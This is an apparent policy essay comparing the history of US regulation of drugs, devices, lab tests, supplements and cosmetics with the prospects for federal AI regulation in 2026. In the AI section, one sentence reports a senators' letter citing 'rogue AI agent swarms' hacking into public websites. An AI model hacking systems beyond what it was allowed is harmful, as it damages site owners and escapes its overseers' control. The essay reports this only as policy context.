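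Device makers had their own reasons to want a federal law. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled that a laboratory disc for testing antibiotics counted as a drug, which let the FDA impose full drug rules on products such as soft contact lenses. Device makers also faced state laws. The Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) cites a count of 13 state device laws by 1976, and California had required approval before sale since 1970. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device used by two million American women, then caused serious infections and several deaths. At Senate hearings in 1973, all 20 witnesses, including industry groups, agreed that the country needed a device law.

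The FDA also pushed for legislation. Without clear authority, it compiled an inventory of about 8,000 devices and set up panels to classify them. Hutt says it did this partly to get the House's attention. He helped write the final bill, so his account may give the agency's tactics too much credit.

The 1969 ruling widened the FDA's power, which gave device makers a reason to negotiate. The 2025 judgment on laboratory tests had the opposite effect. The large laboratories had negotiated over the VALID Act because they preferred it to an FDA rule, and the Texas judge removed the threat of such a rule.

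Congress left older devices on sale and allowed new ones that were substantially equivalent to them. In 2005 the FDA authorized 3,148 devices on this basis and gave full approval to 32. According to Hutt, the equivalence route began as a notice to tell the agency what was on the market, and until 1990 a company could send the notice and start selling. Supplement companies that fear a product list would lead to review therefore have a precedent, though moving from notice to review for devices took Congress 14 years and another law.

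### Pap smears and the laboratory law of 1988

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal published "Lax Laboratories", which reported that laboratories were missing cervical cancers because they paid staff to read Pap smears quickly. The Virginia General Assembly's *Clinical Laboratory Testing* (1989) reports that residents learned from the coverage that the state had no law governing private laboratories that read Pap smears. Virginia legislators introduced five resolutions and a bill in one session. Congress passed CLIA in October 1988, less than a year after the article.

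Sandra Mahkorn, a doctor writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, attacked the law in *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs* (Mahkorn, 1995). She argued that officials could already have closed the worst Pap laboratories under the 1967 act. Congress instead extended federal rules to at least 100,000 laboratories in doctors' offices, which had not caused the scandal. These are fair criticisms of how Congress reacted, but officials had not used their existing power to protect the women whose cancers went unnoticed.

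The reform moved slowly once the publicity ended. The main rules took effect only in 1992. A year later the White House wanted to exempt 85,000 small laboratories, partly to win doctors' support for its health plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rules for Doctors' Office Labs May Ease* (1993). Misread Pap smears had prompted the law, which required competency tests for the people who read them, but officials did not hold the first national test until 2005. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smear Doctors Defend Know-How* reported failure rates between 9 and 41 percent, depending on the group of staff. The House had already voted to suspend the tests for at least a year.

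### Compounded drugs and the 2012 meningitis outbreak

Compounding, in which a pharmacist mixes a drug for a particular patient, has the history closest to that of laboratory tests. The FDA left it mostly to the states for about fifty years. In the 1980s and 1990s, some pharmacies began to produce large batches and ship them across state lines. In 1992, the year of its draft guide on laboratory tests, the FDA issued a policy listing signs that a pharmacy was really a manufacturer. Pharmacies challenged the policy in court, and the courts issued conflicting rulings. *The Drug Quality and Security Act of 2013* (Kim, 2017) describes how nobody had clear authority over the business.

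Contaminated steroid injections from a single pharmacy, the New England Compounding Center, ended the standoff. Starting in the summer of 2012, they caused fungal meningitis and other illnesses in more than 800 people in 23 states, 64 of whom died. President Obama signed a new law in November 2013.

The law was mild given the death toll. Registration with the FDA is voluntary for large compounders, but those that register must pay fees, report injuries and meet quality standards. Holland & Knight (2013), a law firm, explained that Congress expected market forces to push pharmacies to register. The law also stops registered compounders from routinely copying drugs already on the market, except during shortages. PharmTech's *Congress Revises Rules for Drug Compounding and Supply-Chain Security* notes that this restriction was important to drug manufacturers.

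Compounding has since become a large business again. *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?* (Semuels, 2026) describes a patient who paid $250 a month for a compounded weight-loss drug instead of $399 for the branded one. In September 2026 the FDA warned a major pharmacy that it was making compounded copies in "inordinate amounts", according to CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* But a month later the FDA's parent department let small pharmacies make a different group of products, six peptides that the FDA has not approved (Lupkin, 2026, *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides*).

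### Cosmetics, 2022

Cosmetics regulation had barely changed since 1938, and no single disaster led to its reform. The closest was the case of WEN, a brand of hair conditioner. By 2016 the FDA had received 127 complaints directly from WEN users, and it then learned that the company had received more than 21,000, many about hair loss. No law had required the company to report them, as was also true of Metabolife's ephedra complaints.

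Senators Dianne Feinstein and Susan Collins introduced a bill to reform cosmetics regulation in 2015. Large cosmetics companies backed federal rules as states, led by California, began to ban ingredients one by one. The law that passed in December 2022 requires companies to register their factories, list their products, report serious injuries and keep evidence that their products are safe. It also allows the FDA to order recalls. It does not require approval before sale, and it exempts the smallest companies from many of its requirements. States may no longer impose their own listing or reporting rules, but they may still ban ingredients.

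The Congress that required cosmetics companies to list their products did not pass a listing requirement for supplements. Because the two requirements were alike, the reason was probably political. Most of the cosmetics industry wanted the law, while supplement companies were split, and no state was threatening them with a listing rule of its own.

### Three additions to the supplement rules

Congress and the FDA did tighten the supplement rules three times after DSHEA without changing who must prove what.

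The ephedra affair led to the 2006 law requiring supplement companies to report serious injuries to the FDA. The trade groups supported it, and Senator Hatch, DSHEA's author, sponsored it. The FDA received 948 reports about supplements in the first ten months of 2008, up from 298 in the same months of 2007, according to congressional auditors. Steve Mister, then head of the Council for Responsible Nutrition, wrote in NutraIngredients' *Goin' Back in Time with DSHEA* that, with hindsight, the industry would have wanted this duty in the law from the start. The reports still missed a great deal, and doctors in Hawaii were the ones who noticed the 2013 hepatitis outbreak.

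The 2007 manufacturing rule requires companies to confirm the identity of their ingredients and keep production records. DSHEA had authorized such a rule in 1994, but the rule did not fully apply to the smallest firms until 2010. A company can comply fully and still sell a dangerous herb, because the rule concerns whether the capsule contains what the label lists. In 2014, Mister complained that the FDA had still never inspected some firms.

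The 2011 food safety law gave the FDA power to order recalls. Congress passed it mainly because of food poisoning, including a salmonella outbreak from peanut products that killed nine people, but it also covers supplements because they are legally food. Before ordering a recall, the agency must find a reasonable probability that a product will cause serious harm or death, and must let the company recall it voluntarily. In 2013 the FDA threatened to use this power against OxyElite Pro, and the company recalled it. The agency issued its first order in 2018, against a seller of kratom capsules contaminated with salmonella. The power works well for contamination, which a laboratory can confirm in days. It would have helped much less with ephedra, because the dispute was over the herb's effects on people.

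### The cases side by side

| Law | Visible disaster | Identifiable product | Industry support | State laws pressing for uniformity | Trigger to law | Left exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1962 | Yes, mostly abroad | Yes | No | No | Under 1 year from the discovery | Older drugs, pending review |
| Devices, 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 1973 | Yes | 14 years from the first proposal | Older devices and their equivalents |
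| Laboratories, 1988 | Yes | A type of test | Little from doctors | Few | Under 1 year | Clinical validity |
| Supplement injury reports, 2006 | Yes | Yes | Yes | State ephedra bans | Almost 4 years from Steve Bechler's death | Minor injuries |
| Food recalls, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | 2 years | Review before sale |
| Compounding, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Drug manufacturers | Yes, on tracing drugs | Just over 1 year | Pharmacies that do not register |
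| Cosmetics, 2022 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | 7 years from the first bill | Review before sale; small firms |

The quickest laws followed a harm that the public could trace to a particular product or kind of test. Such a harm let Congress act against the industry's wishes, as it did in 1962, but Congress also needed a draft to work from. Kefauver had been holding hearings for almost three years when the thalidomide story broke. Congress dropped the device proposal, which was new.

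The device and cosmetics laws took far longer and depended more on their industries, which came to prefer one federal law to alternatives that included a growing number of state rules.

Every law in the table left something out. The drug and device laws spared products already on sale. Hutt explains why with the example of food additives. In 1958, Congress gave makers of existing additives three years to win approval, but had to extend the deadline twice because neither the companies nor the FDA could meet it. The 1962 drug law left the FDA with about 8,000 old applications to reassess, and 20 products were still unresolved 48 years later.

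The table also shows that remedies became lighter over time. The laws of 1962 and 1976 expanded review before sale, while the later ones added inspections, reports, registration and recalls. Seven cases are too few to prove a trend, but the most recent example of a scandal bringing back full approval is fifty years old.

### Why Theranos did not lead to a new law

The table has so few cases and so many columns that almost any pattern could fit, so any apparent pattern needs testing on scandals after which Congress did not act. Theranos shared almost every feature of the cases in which Congress acted quickly. The company was famous, the faulty product was easy to identify, and some patients had received false results about serious illnesses. Yet more than ten years after the Wall Street Journal's exposé, Congress has not passed a law in response.

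Legislators may not have acted partly because the existing law eventually worked, so they could see the problem as a crime rather than a gap in the rules. Other factors must also have mattered, because in 1988 Congress acted even though officials already had power over the worst Pap laboratories.

The stronger difference is that nobody could give a death toll for Theranos. The Pap smear articles opened with a woman who had died at 34 after a missed diagnosis, and investigators counted 64 deaths in the meningitis outbreak. Theranos customers mostly got a frightening or falsely reassuring result and then a second test. There was also no bill ready, since the first draft of the VALID Act came three years after the story broke.

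Even after the Theranos scandal, the CLIA rules that caught the company may be loosened. CMS is expected to propose the change after its consultation, according to Sundling (2026) in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*. Sundling, a doctor, opposes the change and asked readers to write to the agency.

Pressure to change a law can also fade when regulators manage to act under it. Ephedra was a known product linked to deaths, including a famous person's, but the FDA banned it in 2004 without a new law. Congress then had less reason to reconsider the burden of proof that had delayed the ban for so long.

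### AI at the end of 2026

The known incidents involving AI agents in 2026 have moved legislators, but unlike thalidomide, they have not yet produced a list of victims. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded a vote on their bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that their letter cited "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public websites. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human existence.

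Deaths have already led to legislation on a narrower AI product. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, alleging that its product had contributed to her teenage son's suicide. Within a year, California passed a law on companion chatbots. Like the compounding law, it dealt with the product in the news, and it did not cover the testing of frontier models.

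Legislators are better prepared than they were for Theranos. They already have the three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. After a disaster, Congress would probably start from one of these texts, whether or not it fitted the disaster. The first law might also be too weak. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, lists the steamboat act of 1838 among the laws that failed to prevent the harm they targeted, and Congress had to legislate again in 1852 and 1871.

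Most Americans favor regulating AI, but few vote based on it. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, but hardly any voters in the 2026 midterms named AI as their most important issue. Voters' priorities can change quickly. The press had mostly ignored thalidomide for months before July 1962, and by October the Senate and House had voted unanimously for stricter drug regulation. The polls measure how the public might react to a disaster, but they are a poor guide to whether Congress will act without one.

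State pressure for AI rules resembles the pressure for device rules in the 1970s. California has a disclosure law, New York's takes effect in January, Illinois has a similar framework, and developers want uniform rules. Federal law displaced state authority over devices most fully where the FDA had checked safety itself, which suggests that the federal government might have to offer similar review of AI in return for uniform rules. *Riegel* blocked state injury claims over a device that the FDA had fully approved, whereas an earlier ruling had allowed them over one cleared only as equivalent to an older device.

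The AI industry is more divided than the cosmetics companies were. Some developers have drafted or backed federal rules, while others fund candidates who oppose such rules. All signatories to the White House accord can also cite it as a voluntary alternative.

Exemptions would also work differently for AI. The 1976 law exempted old devices, which wore out or became obsolete, although their equivalents did not. A badly chosen AI threshold would instead exempt new models. California's first frontier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost over $100 million. The law review article cites a projection that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Developers could therefore have trained increasingly powerful models that the bill would not have covered.

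In September House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that his chamber would not act on AI before the election. Democrats take over in January 2027, which removes that obstacle, but most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Solender notes that the parties now cooperate mostly after crises. The Kennedy White House was slow to back Kefauver, but Trump went further in September, dismissing the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". In June his administration had also restricted two Anthropic models without a new statute. A president who can already stop a model may see little need for a law, just as the ephedra ban took the pressure off Congress in 2004.

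## What the exemptions gained and what strict review cost

The two exemptions have lasted partly because their defenders have reasonable arguments. Before 1994 the FDA acted against some supplements without evidence that they harmed anyone. In early 2020 its emergency rules kept laboratories from using their own Covid-19 tests while the only authorized test was failing. These episodes are better documented than the broader benefits the two industries claim.

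### Black currant oil

In October 1988 the FDA seized 200 bottles of black currant oil capsules belonging to Oakmont Investment. The agency suspected that the oil was unhealthy but could not prove it. It accepted that the same oil was a food when sold as a liquid and taken by the spoonful, and it could remove a food from sale only by proving harm. But the law presumes a food additive unsafe unless experts generally recognize it as safe. The FDA argued that putting the oil in a capsule made it an additive, because it was then one component of a product that also contained gelatin and glycerin.

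Two federal appeals courts rejected this argument in early 1993. In *United States v. 29 Cartons*, Judge Selya (1993) called the FDA's reading "nonsensical" and said that without the oil, a customer would have only an empty capsule. The other court described an "Alice-in-Wonderland approach" that let the FDA shift the burden of proof to sellers (Hegefeld, 2000, *Overview of Federal Regulation of Dietary Supplements*). By then the case over Oakmont's 200 bottles had lasted more than four years.

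Senator Orrin Hatch emphasized these cases when the Senate passed its version of DSHEA. In his speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *To Amend the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1994), he said that the FDA could not lose under its theory, since it needed only a statement from one of its own scientists that experts did not regard the product as safe. He also attacked an FDA report on 528 supplements with unsupported claims, saying that 34 of them did not exist, 142 were assigned to the wrong company and 25 appeared more than once. Even if he was right about all of these errors, more than 300 entries were unaffected.

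The courts had stopped the FDA's worst practice before Congress passed DSHEA, but only for capsules with a single active ingredient. In 1992 another appeals court had accepted the additive theory for a product that combined evening primrose oil with vitamin E, so companies that sold such mixtures still had good reason to want a new law.

### Folic acid

The folic acid case was about what sellers could say on labels. Folic acid, a B vitamin, reduces the risk of neural tube defects, serious malformations of the brain and spine such as spina bifida. In 1991 a British trial found that a high daily dose cut the risk by about 70 percent among women who had already had an affected pregnancy. That November the FDA proposed not to allow a health claim about this benefit. In September 1992 the Public Health Service, which includes the FDA, recommended that all women who could become pregnant consume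 0.4 milligrams a day, but supplement sellers still could not print the reason on their bottles.

The FDA proposed allowing the claim in October 1993, and supplement labels could carry it from July 1994, more than 21 months after the recommendation. The agency's notice, *Food Labeling* (1994), put the number of affected births at about 2,500 a year and repeated an official estimate that adequate folic acid could prevent about half of them. The Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported at the time that Hatch and Representative Bill Richardson cited the FDA's refusal as one reason 59 senators and 136 House members had cosponsored DSHEA.

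The FDA's historian, Junod (2001), defends the agency's caution. The British trial used ten times the dose the Public Health Service later recommended, and it studied only women at unusually high risk. Large amounts of folic acid can also hide the signs of vitamin B12 deficiency, which is common among older people. Better evidence for ordinary doses and women at ordinary risk arrived during 1992. Congress then added to the delay, because the one-year moratorium Hatch had sought on new supplement labeling rules also covered the folic acid claim.

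If a label had led every woman to start taking enough folic acid, it would have prevented roughly 2,200 cases of neural tube defects over the 21 months. The real number was probably far smaller. European governments have long advised women to take folic acid before pregnancy, but *Prevention of Neural Tube Defects in Europe* (Morris, Addor and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that only about a quarter do so at the right time, and reports no material fall in these defects since 1998.

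The United States made folic acid mandatory in enriched flour and other grain products that year. The rate of the two main defects fell from 0.76 to 0.56 per 1,000 births, or about 800 fewer cases a year at four million annual births. Other factors may have caused some of the decline, but it suggests that the larger gain came from a federal mandate that reached women who never read a vitamin label.

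DSHEA would not have prevented the delay, because it still required FDA authorization for claims about preventing disease. Courts later loosened that rule on free speech grounds. Citeline reported that in 2001, under a court order, the FDA allowed a stronger folic acid claim with a disclaimer saying that the agency did not endorse it.

### Choice and price

The Natural Products Association argues that approval before sale would reduce access to supplements, end innovation in ingredients and raise prices. It gives no figures, but effects in that direction are plausible. For example, American supermarkets sell melatonin, a hormone that many people take for sleep or jet lag, for a few dollars, while in Britain it generally requires a prescription. American shoppers save time and probably money, but they get less assurance about the contents. In 2023, researchers tested 25 brands of melatonin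 gummies and found inaccurate labels on 22, including one product that contained more than three times the stated dose.

Sales show demand for supplements, but they are a poor measure of benefit because many buyers wrongly believe that the government has checked the products. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of medical experts, found too little evidence to say whether multivitamins prevent heart disease or cancer. It recommended against taking beta carotene or vitamin E to prevent either disease. It does recommend folic acid for women who may become pregnant. The health benefits of easy access are therefore well established for a few ingredients and unknown for most. People may also reasonably value being able to choose for themselves, a benefit that trials can't measure.

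### Tests for rare diseases and new treatments

The strongest argument for the laboratory exemption is economic. A manufacturer has little reason to develop a kit for a disease that affects a few hundred people, and even less if it must also pay for an FDA application. A hospital laboratory can make the test because it already has the staff and machines. At a large university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, nearly half of the different tests were the laboratory's own, but unmodified commercial kits produced more than 97 percent of the results. Eliminating laboratory-made tests would barely reduce the total amount of testing, but it would leave some patients without a test.

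Laboratories can also move quickly when medicine changes. In 2004 researchers discovered that mutations in the EGFR gene predict whether certain drugs will work against a patient's lung cancer. Some laboratories offered a test within about a year, while the FDA approved the first test kit in 2013. The gap arose partly because manufacturers chose when to develop a kit and run the trials, not only because of FDA review. But for several years, patients whose doctors wanted this information depended on laboratory-made tests.

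The Association for Molecular Pathology says the present system lets laboratories adopt new findings quickly and modify tests as knowledge advances. In *Federal Court Vacates FDA Rule on Laboratory Developed Testing Services*, the American Clinical Laboratory Association called the 2025 judgment a victory for patients' access to tests. Neither group estimates how many patients the faster route has helped. The FDA accepted part of their argument when it wrote exceptions into its 2024 rule.

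### Covid-19 testing in 2020

The exemption had never covered tests for a declared emergency. On 4 February 2020 the government declared that the circumstances justified emergency authorization of Covid-19 tests, which requires less evidence than ordinary approval. The FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) the same day. The procedure was meant to speed up testing, but it slowed down university laboratories, which normally could have designed a test, checked it under CLIA and used it on their own patients without the FDA's authorization.

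The CDC's test then failed in many of the public health laboratories that received it. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), many laboratories could not use it for weeks, and no other test was authorized. The FDA had expected the CDC's test to meet early demand, as was usual, and was slow to realize how little testing was happening. It had limited contact with the laboratories.

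On 29 February the FDA began letting qualified laboratories use a test once they had validated it themselves and send in their application afterward. In a later version of its *Policy for diagnostic tests for Coronavirus Disease-2019 during the public health emergency*, the agency explained that the country needed more tests and more places to run them. By September 2021 it had used enforcement discretion for 370 Covid-19 tests, according to G2 Intelligence, a trade publication for laboratories.

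More tests arrived, and some of them were poor. The FDA examined the first 125 requests from laboratories to authorize tests for the virus's genetic material and found design or validation problems in 82, about two-thirds. These problems did not necessarily mean that the tests gave wrong results. Patient samples for validation were scarce, many laboratories had never dealt with the FDA before, and some fixed the problem and received authorization. Still, the finding resembles New York State's experience with laboratories' applications. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that the FDA eventually authorized some of the tests already in use, denied others because of performance or data problems, and never reviewed the rest.

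Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths caused by the lost weeks in February. Rinehart's *Improving the FDA* cites a model in which rapid home tests, available from June to December 2020, would have averted 117,000 deaths and added $395 billion to the economy. That estimate covers a later period and a different product. Companies sell home tests as kits, which the laboratory exemption would not have covered. The estimate is evidence about the harm from slow review in general, and it depends on how many people would have tested themselves and stayed home after a positive result.

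The policy of 29 February was a compromise between making laboratories wait and leaving them alone. Patients could get a test while the FDA checked the evidence, and the agency could find and stop bad tests. An outside review later recommended that the FDA plan how it would validate tests and assign staff in an emergency, and the agency agreed. But after the 2025 judgment, it might have no power to look at laboratories' data in the next pandemic.

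### Europe's diagnostics regulation

The European Union adopted stricter review for lab tests in 2017. Previously, manufacturers could declare most tests compliant themselves. The new regulation sorts tests by risk and requires most of them to be checked by notified bodies, independent organizations that governments appoint to check products. The European Commission estimated that the share of tests needing such a check would rise from about 8 percent to about 80 percent.

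The regulation began to apply in May 2022, when only about half a dozen notified bodies were ready to do the work. The EU had already given existing tests more time, and in 2024 it extended the deadlines again. Manufacturers now have until the end of 2027 for the riskiest existing tests and until 2028 or 2029 for lower-risk ones. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation.

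The regulation still lets hospitals make their own tests under stated conditions. They may not produce tests on an industrial scale or transfer them to another organization, and from the end of 2030 they must justify why no equivalent commercial test would serve their patients. The first two conditions are close to what the FDA assumed about laboratories in 1976 but never wrote down. A national company that tests samples from across a continent would be very unlikely to qualify.

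In a 2021 survey by MedTech Europe, an industry association, manufacturers expected to withdraw about a fifth of their tests. The survey recorded the stated plans of companies with an interest in delay, and the extensions then removed much of the pressure to withdraw tests. Because of the extensions, there is also little evidence yet on whether the regulation has made tests more accurate. Europe's experience shows that a government can pass a review requirement long before it has enough reviewers, and that it will then probably postpone the requirement rather than let products leave the market.

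### What has been measured

| Claimed gain, or cost of review | Best evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Wider choice of supplements | Sales and surveys of use | Demand, without showing a health benefit |
| Lower supplement prices | Trade group statements | Nothing measured |
| Harm from the late folic acid claim | Official estimate of preventable cases | An upper limit |
| Faster tests for new treatments | Individual cases such as EGFR | Speed in those cases |
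| Covid-19 tests held up in February 2020 | Official investigations | The delay, without a count of deaths |
| Tests lost under the EU regulation | Manufacturers' surveys | Expectations |

The evidence on harms and benefits is also uneven. Geller's estimate of emergency visits measures injuries from supplements, but no comparable number exists for their benefits. For laboratory tests, nobody has counted the patients helped by fast tests or those hurt by bad ones.

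But the gains and the harms often come from different products. Weight-loss and energy supplements accounted for most supplement-related emergency visits for heart symptoms, while the argument for easy access is strongest for ordinary vitamins. Lab tests have the clearest benefits when a hospital serves patients with a rare disease, and the worst documented harms came from screening that companies offered to large numbers of healthy people. Reviewing only the risky products would therefore keep much of what the exemptions gained, and the VALID Act would have done this for tests. But someone has to decide which products are risky, and the black currant oil cases help explain why supplement companies did not trust the FDA to do it.

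### The costs of AI rules

Opponents of AI regulation make similar arguments about small companies, delay and rules that go out of date. The fullest recent test of these arguments was the debate over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* summarizes the critics' fear that startups could not afford to comply, leaving large companies with less competition.

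That fear is reasonable wherever compliance has a fixed cost. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for checking. A study for the Commission estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had none. A large company can spread that cost over many products, which a startup with one product cannot do. These figures were forecasts, and the best measured evidence comes from the EU's 2018 privacy regulation. Four economists found in 2022 that it led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and cut the arrival of new ones by half. But that law applied to almost every app that handled personal data, including those made by tiny companies.

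The newer American rules are much narrower. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a typical startup has no direct compliance costs. It could still be affected indirectly if a developer withdrew or delayed a model it uses. The law has applied for less than a year, and claims that it has helped or hurt innovation are still guesses.

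Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and run, objected specifically to SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, which is impossible once strangers have copies. Amendments limited the duty to copies the developer controls. The critics also said fear of liability could stop developers from sharing models at all, which would hurt researchers and small firms that cannot train their own. But a published model cannot be recalled as a supplement can. The Covid-19 compromise, in which laboratories started first and the FDA checked afterward, would work for a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, but an open-weight model can only be usefully checked before release.

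Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in 2024 after the Irish privacy regulator raised objections, and released it there in March 2025. The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models are an American example of delay. The harm from a delay depends on what people can use in the meantime. In February 2020 most laboratories had no working alternative to the CDC's test, but a customer who waits 30 days for a new AI model can usually keep using the previous one. The wait matters more to people who need the new model to find weaknesses in their software before attackers do, so a review should give them early access. It also matters to a developer whose model may lead the market for only a few months.

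The claim that rules go out of date has the best evidence. SB 1047's computing and cost thresholds dated quickly. By February 2025, Anthropic had reportedly trained Claude 3.7 with slightly less computing than the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, and for a few tens of millions of dollars, well below its $100 million threshold. More than 140 startups had warned in 2024 that a fixed measure of computing might not capture a model's risks, and Newsom's veto message made a similar point about small specialized models. An early version of the bill had dealt with part of the problem by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold. Legislators removed that clause after technology companies and trade associations objected to the bill, leaving the kind of threshold that critics then called arbitrary.

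A regulator could update a threshold every year, but it would also need people to do the reviews. The inspector general found that the FDA received a record number of requests for Covid-19 tests, that many of the requests were of low quality, and that the agency had to keep changing its process. Europe ran short of notified bodies to review diagnostic tests, and it proposed postponing parts of the AI Act partly because the technical standards for companies were not ready. Requiring approval for AI models before reviewers had been hired and trained would probably lead to a queue of applications or an extended deadline. The staffing problem is smaller for frontier models than it was for laboratory tests, because only a few companies train frontier models, while the FDA faced about 10,000 new tests a year.

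## Which patterns carry over to AI

There is reason to expect the patterns from supplement and laboratory test regulation in AI only where similar causes are at work, and that varies by product. Health chatbots are most like supplements, because people use both to look after themselves without seeing a doctor and the FDA classifies both by the seller's stated purpose. Other consumer applications, such as writing assistants and companion chatbots, have less in common with supplements. Frontier models have little in common with them, but federal policy on these models has started to resemble the FDA's policy on laboratories.

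### What earlier writers took from the FDA

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable AI systems. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects these proposals and several others. In one, Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell recommended applying different levels of scrutiny to different algorithms, much as the FDA has different powers over drugs and supplements. Supplements are a poor example, though, because the FDA's weaker powers over them helped keep ephedra on sale for a decade.

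Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, makes the fullest case for copying the drug rules in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. The institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause on larger AI models. Before the 1938 law, a drug company that paid for safety tests lost ground to competitors that skipped them, and the law removed that disadvantage by requiring the tests. Javorsky thinks AI developers are in the same position and should have to prove that their systems are safe. Javorsky also acknowledges that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and blames this partly on regulators who fear political fallout from a bad approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) also describes the FDA as a success, along with the Federal Aviation Administration, and proposes a similar system for AI. Under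 that system, a company could not sell a model, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator had approved it on the basis of experiments.

Carpenter and Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?*, concluding that approval rules would suit frontier AI badly if governments applied them simplistically. Carpenter's (2024) summary of the paper gives several reasons: the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, and the risks may be transmissible. Drug trials largely avoid these problems because they test a fixed compound for outcomes chosen in advance, and one patient's side effects do not spread to other people.

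AI Now convened a group to compare AI regulation with the FDA, and many members said that AI does not need an FDA, "at least not in that exact form". The institute found that FDA-style review fits specific applications best. It suggested looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole system as a guide for the general models underneath those applications. It also stressed that requiring approval makes companies produce knowledge, since drug makers had to find out what their drugs did before they could sell them.

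Most of these writers started from the FDA because it is famous. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) instead searched all federal agencies for useful comparisons in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They scored agencies on the strictness of their rules, staff expertise, fines against large companies, and attention to risk and to uncertainty. The FDA reached the 97th percentile overall, behind the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Reserve and several other financial regulators, but it scored zero on uncertainty.

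The FDA's score of zero is weak evidence about how the agency handles uncertainty. The researchers counted words in published regulations, and FDA reviewers weigh uncertain evidence every day whether or not a regulation uses those words. They offered the scores as a way to choose case studies and did not endorse any of the agencies. The ranking is still a good reason not to treat the FDA as the only precedent. Experts the researchers interviewed pointed to the EPA's rules on possible carcinogens, which officials often have to write while the danger is still uncertain.

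Nearly all of this work draws on prescription drugs, where FDA review is strictest. Supplements and laboratory tests provide evidence about lighter regulation, which is mostly what AI companies face now.

### Claims written to avoid review

Supplement sellers write "supports" because the wording of a label decides whether the FDA reviews the product. The same is almost entirely true of health chatbots. Without changing how its chatbot behaves, a developer can call it a source of information and say it does not diagnose. The FDA has not yet decided whether to treat a chatbot's replies as evidence of what the product is for. If it does, careful wording would protect chatbot makers less than it protects supplement sellers.

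Most other consumer AI applications face no premarket review in the United States, so their makers gain little from careful wording except some protection against the FTC. Many don't need careful wording even for that because, as AI Now points out, makers of general-purpose systems seldom make claims specific enough to test. Supplement sellers had to learn to write vague claims, whereas AI makers can simply describe a product as "a helpful assistant."

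Rules for frontier models mostly depend on computing power, so developers may be tempted to stay under the threshold. AI Now noted in 2024 that the federal threshold of 10^26 operations was just above the largest model then in use and therefore covered no existing system. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was later slightly below the same threshold. Neither fact shows that anyone trained a smaller model to avoid the rules. A developer that did so might end up with a worse product, while a supplement seller loses very little by changing a verb in a health claim. This pattern of avoiding rules is therefore probably weaker for frontier models than for any other kind of AI.

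Labels and claims also do not help people who never see them. AI Now distinguishes the users of an AI system, such as employers, banks and police forces, from the people they use it on, who often do not know about it. Better disclosure to customers would therefore help people such as rejected job applicants even less than it has helped supplement shoppers, who can at least read the disclaimer on a bottle of fish oil.

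### The burden of proof

The ephedra ban took ten years partly because the law made the FDA prove danger and let companies keep their evidence to themselves. Someone harmed by an ordinary AI application today faces much the same problem. Regulators mostly enforce existing law on AI after harm occurs, and AI Now lists proving liability, and then causation, as significant barriers. The FDA would have a somewhat easier task with a health chatbot, because it would only have to show that the product has a medical purpose, and the developer would then have to supply the safety evidence.

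The government carried no such burden of proof for frontier models in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models without publishing any proof of danger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation, and that Anthropic had to negotiate in private to have the controls lifted. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI, yet it considers this informal system worse in some ways, because regulators following an established process have to give technical reasons that a company can contest. The administration could move quickly because it used export controls, a national security power that the government could not plausibly have used against diet pills.

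That power is unlikely to reach a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. For frontier models, whether the pattern carries over depends on what Congress passes. The July version of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both have put the burden back on the government. A September Senate draft would instead have combined a power to block models with a duty of care, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care normally means a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

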